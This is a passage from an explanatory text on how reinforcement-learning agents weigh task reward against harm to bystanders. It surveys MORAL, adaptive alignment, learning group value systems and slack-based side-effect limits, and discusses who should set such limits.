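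This is a procedure, and it doesn't show how well people choose. The display can also influence the choice. An owner who sees only "A: 24 steps, B: 25 steps, C: 33 steps" has no reason to avoid A. Adding the neighbour's returns of −123, −33 and −25 would probably change many people's minds, but only if they care about the neighbour.

### Inferring the weight from answers

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, had an algorithm infer the weights while the agent trained. It starts with demonstrations from one or more experts and learns a separate reward function from each expert's behaviour. It then repeats these steps:

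1. Train the agent on a weighted sum of the rewards, using the average of all the weights that are still plausible.
2. Show an expert two of the agent's episodes and ask which is better.
3. Update the plausibility of each possible set of weights.

The update assumes that the expert usually prefers the episode with the higher weighted return, and makes more mistakes when the two are close:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_1)}}{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_1)} + e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_2)}}$$

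Here $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ is the vector of total rewards in episode τ. Suppose the expert compares B with C in Craft World, and the task's weight is 1. With a coefficient of 0.5, B is 4 points better, so the formula gives a 98% probability that the expert will choose it. With a coefficient of 0.9, B is only 0.8 points better and the probability is 69%. If the expert picks B, coefficients well above 1 become very unlikely. The algorithm looks for pairs where either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

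In one test, an agent had to use a fire extinguisher and also rescue six people within 75 steps. Peschl and colleagues simulated an expert who always preferred to save more people and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. The table compares their method with an earlier one that learns a single reward from comparisons:

| Method | Answers | People saved | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
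| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Single learned reward | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

MORAL was given 50 demonstrations and a ready-made reward for using the extinguisher, so the comparison exaggerates how much human effort it saved. In a larger delivery task, it also matched most of the priorities the researchers tried, again with 25 answers each. But formulas generated all the answers. When the researchers replaced a tenth of them with random ones, the error rose sharply, and real people would probably be inconsistent too.

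Another experiment tested a simulated expert with bad intentions, which always preferred the episode with more broken vases. The agent had first learned rewards from two demonstrators who had different goals but both avoided breaking vases. It still broke fewer vases as training went on, because neither learned reward encouraged breaking them. The demonstrators had in effect limited what the expert could choose.

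That protection depends on every reward in the sum accounting for harm. The delivery task had a separate reward that did not count broken vases, and agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases. The Craft World learner's task reward also does not count harm to the neighbour, so an expert who always preferred the quicker exit would end up with A.

MORAL, by Peschl and colleagues, also defers the choice only until training, when the expert answers questions. Training produces a single policy, so changing priorities later would require more training. The method can combine demonstrations from several people, but a single expert decides how to weigh them.

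### Adjusting to reactions

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose leaving the choice until the agent is in use. The agent trains a set of policies in advance and starts with a default, either the same for everyone or based on what is known about the user. After each run, it observes the user's reaction, such as a facial expression or a sigh, and works out whether a different policy would suit the user better. For objective $i$, one suggested update is

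$$\Delta_i = k_i\,\hat{\zeta}\,(R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}) - \tau_i$$

where $\hat{\zeta}$ is the strength of the reaction on a standard scale, $k_i$ scales the adjustment and $\tau_i$ is a threshold. The agent could switch to the policy that best fits the new preferences or move one step along the Pareto front at a time.

Users wouldn't have to understand weights or answer questions, and the agent could store a profile for each of them. But someone still has to supply the ideal level for each objective and choose the default. The proposal includes no experiments, and it assumes that the agent can tell what caused a reaction, though a frown might mean that the robot blocked the pavement or that it was late.

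The bigger problem for bystanders is whose face the agent watches. The Craft World learner's owner may be pleased when it gets back a step early, but the agent can't see the reaction of the neighbour who is stuck inside. A camera could also record passers-by, but the designer would then have to decide how much a stranger's frown counts against the owner's smile, which means choosing the original weight between task reward and harm to bystanders.

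Harland and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can correct misaligned behaviour only after it has happened, and that correction alone may not make up for the harm. They suggest adding explanations and reparations. These may be enough for a late parcel but are hardly enough for a serious injury, so the default matters most where the possible harm is worst.

### Learning what groups of people value

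In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) look for groups of people who share priorities. They assume that members of a society largely agree on what a value such as safety means, but disagree about how much it matters. Each person compares pairs of episodes, saying which is better for each value and which is better overall. The algorithm then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall choices and adjusting the groups' weights and the shared reward for each value. A weight-conditioned policy produces behaviour suited to each group.

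They tested this on two simulated societies. One had 15 agents with five different weightings of professionalism and saving lives in a burning building. The other had 28 agents with 14 weightings of speed, comfort and pedestrian safety in a small driving world. The table shows how often a group's ranking of two episodes matched that of its members, on comparisons that the algorithms hadn't learned from:

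| Method | Firefighters | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Groups learned from a fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Further questions during training, groups assigned afterwards | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Further questions and grouping during training | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The new method, in the last row, sorted the firefighters into four or five groups and the drivers into four to six. It was less successful at learning what the values meant. In the driving world, its reward for safety matched 88% of the agents' comparisons and its reward for comfort matched 75%. Among the firefighters, fewer than half of the groups' policies were exactly on the true front, though most were close. All the agents were simulated. Each answered hundreds of comparisons, and the method would have to work with far fewer to be practical.

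Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues choose not to merge the groups' preferences into one set for the whole society. This works well if each person has their own agent, but a car on a public road affects people from several groups at once. If one group wants speed and another wants more protection for pedestrians, someone has to decide which policy the car follows. If the owner's group decided, the pedestrians would still have no say. They could, however, be among the people who answer the method's questions.

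### Limiting what the owner can choose

Another option is to let the owner choose only within limits. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, use one kind of limit, called slack. It is the largest loss of task reward that the user will accept in order to reduce side effects. Written for a bystander, the problem is

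$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{\pi}_{\text{bystander}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{\text{task}} \ge V^{*}_{\text{task}} - \delta$$

where $V^{*}_{\text{task}}$ is the best possible task return and δ is the slack. The best task return in Craft World is −24, so a slack of 0 allows only A. A slack of 1 produces B, a slack of 6 produces D if it exists, and a slack of 9 produces C.

Slack needs no exchange rate, and "you may take one extra step" is easy to understand. But it protects the task, and the bystander gets only the protection that fits within the slack. An owner who sets it to 0 strands the neighbour. A large slack can also be wasteful, because the agent uses as much of it as it can. Without D, when the slack rises from 1 to 9, the learner loses another 8 points and the neighbour gains only 8.

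A harm limit constrains harm instead of task reward, as in the thresholded rule that kept the neighbour's return above a set level. The work on slack still shows how to calculate how much task return such a limit would give up. Saisubramanian and colleagues solve the task once normally and once with every harmful action removed. The difference between the two task returns is the smallest slack that avoids the harm, which is 1 point for leaving with the key. A regulator could make the same calculation before banning a harmful action.

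In the 2022 experiments, which included the splashing car and a robot pushing a box past a rug, this cost was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task. As the researchers raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value, harm fell and the cost of the task changed very little. This supports limits where the agent can avoid harm with little loss in task performance, although both environments were small grids and the method is meant only for harms that aren't critical to safety. If the rug covers the whole floor, the robot can't avoid it with any amount of slack, so a ban on the harm would rule out the task.

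The case for a limit is strongest when the harm is large and avoiding it sacrifices little task reward. Suppose a manufacturer allows only coefficients of 0.05 or more in Craft World, so that the neighbour no longer depends on the owner's goodwill. An owner who wanted B or C loses nothing, and one who wanted A loses one point.

A minimum weight is a fragile way to do this, though. If the neighbour's rewards are measured in units ten times as large, a minimum of 0.05 no longer protects anyone. A minimum also works only if the agent responds reliably to its weight, and many agents don't. A limit on the harm itself, such as "the neighbour can always finish", means the same thing when the units change, and an inspector can test for it directly. Neither kind of limit will hold if the owner can steer the agent afterwards, as Mujtaba and colleagues did when they undid the effect of an artificial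 conscience.

There are also good reasons to leave the full range open. Suppose the learner is carrying medicine, and a patient will die if it arrives one step late. The owner would be right to choose A, but a limit would prevent that. The designer could have included the patient's welfare in the rewards, but only if they had thought of this case. Setting a limit is also a decision, and if engineers should not choose the weight, it is not obvious that they should choose its minimum.

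Limits can also be too strict. A high minimum chosen to protect one bystander could hurt another, as the fence did in the garden example. The right minimum can vary by site, as the right weight did in the apple game.

These objections are stronger against high minimums than against a ban on severe harm that is easy to avoid. In the medicine case, the manufacturer could include an emergency override that records who used it and why. The owner could still strand the neighbour, but not by default or without anyone knowing.

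### What no experiment can settle

Experiments can show how much a limit reduces task reward, whether an algorithm recovers someone's priorities from 25 answers, and how often an agent harms people at a given setting, but not whether an owner is entitled to save one point by making a stranger lose 90. The simulated experts in MORAL had authority over the agent only because the researchers gave it to them. The experiment would have worked just as well technically with the neighbour answering the questions, and it might have produced C.

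A city council could workably regulate a robot on a public pavement by setting a limit on collisions and blocked paths. The manufacturer would have to show that every available setting stays within the limit, and the owner could choose freely among those settings. Pedestrians would vote for the council but have no access to the settings, so they would also need somewhere to complain. If the robot recorded its setting during each incident, an investigator could tell whether it had broken the limit or the limit was too loose.
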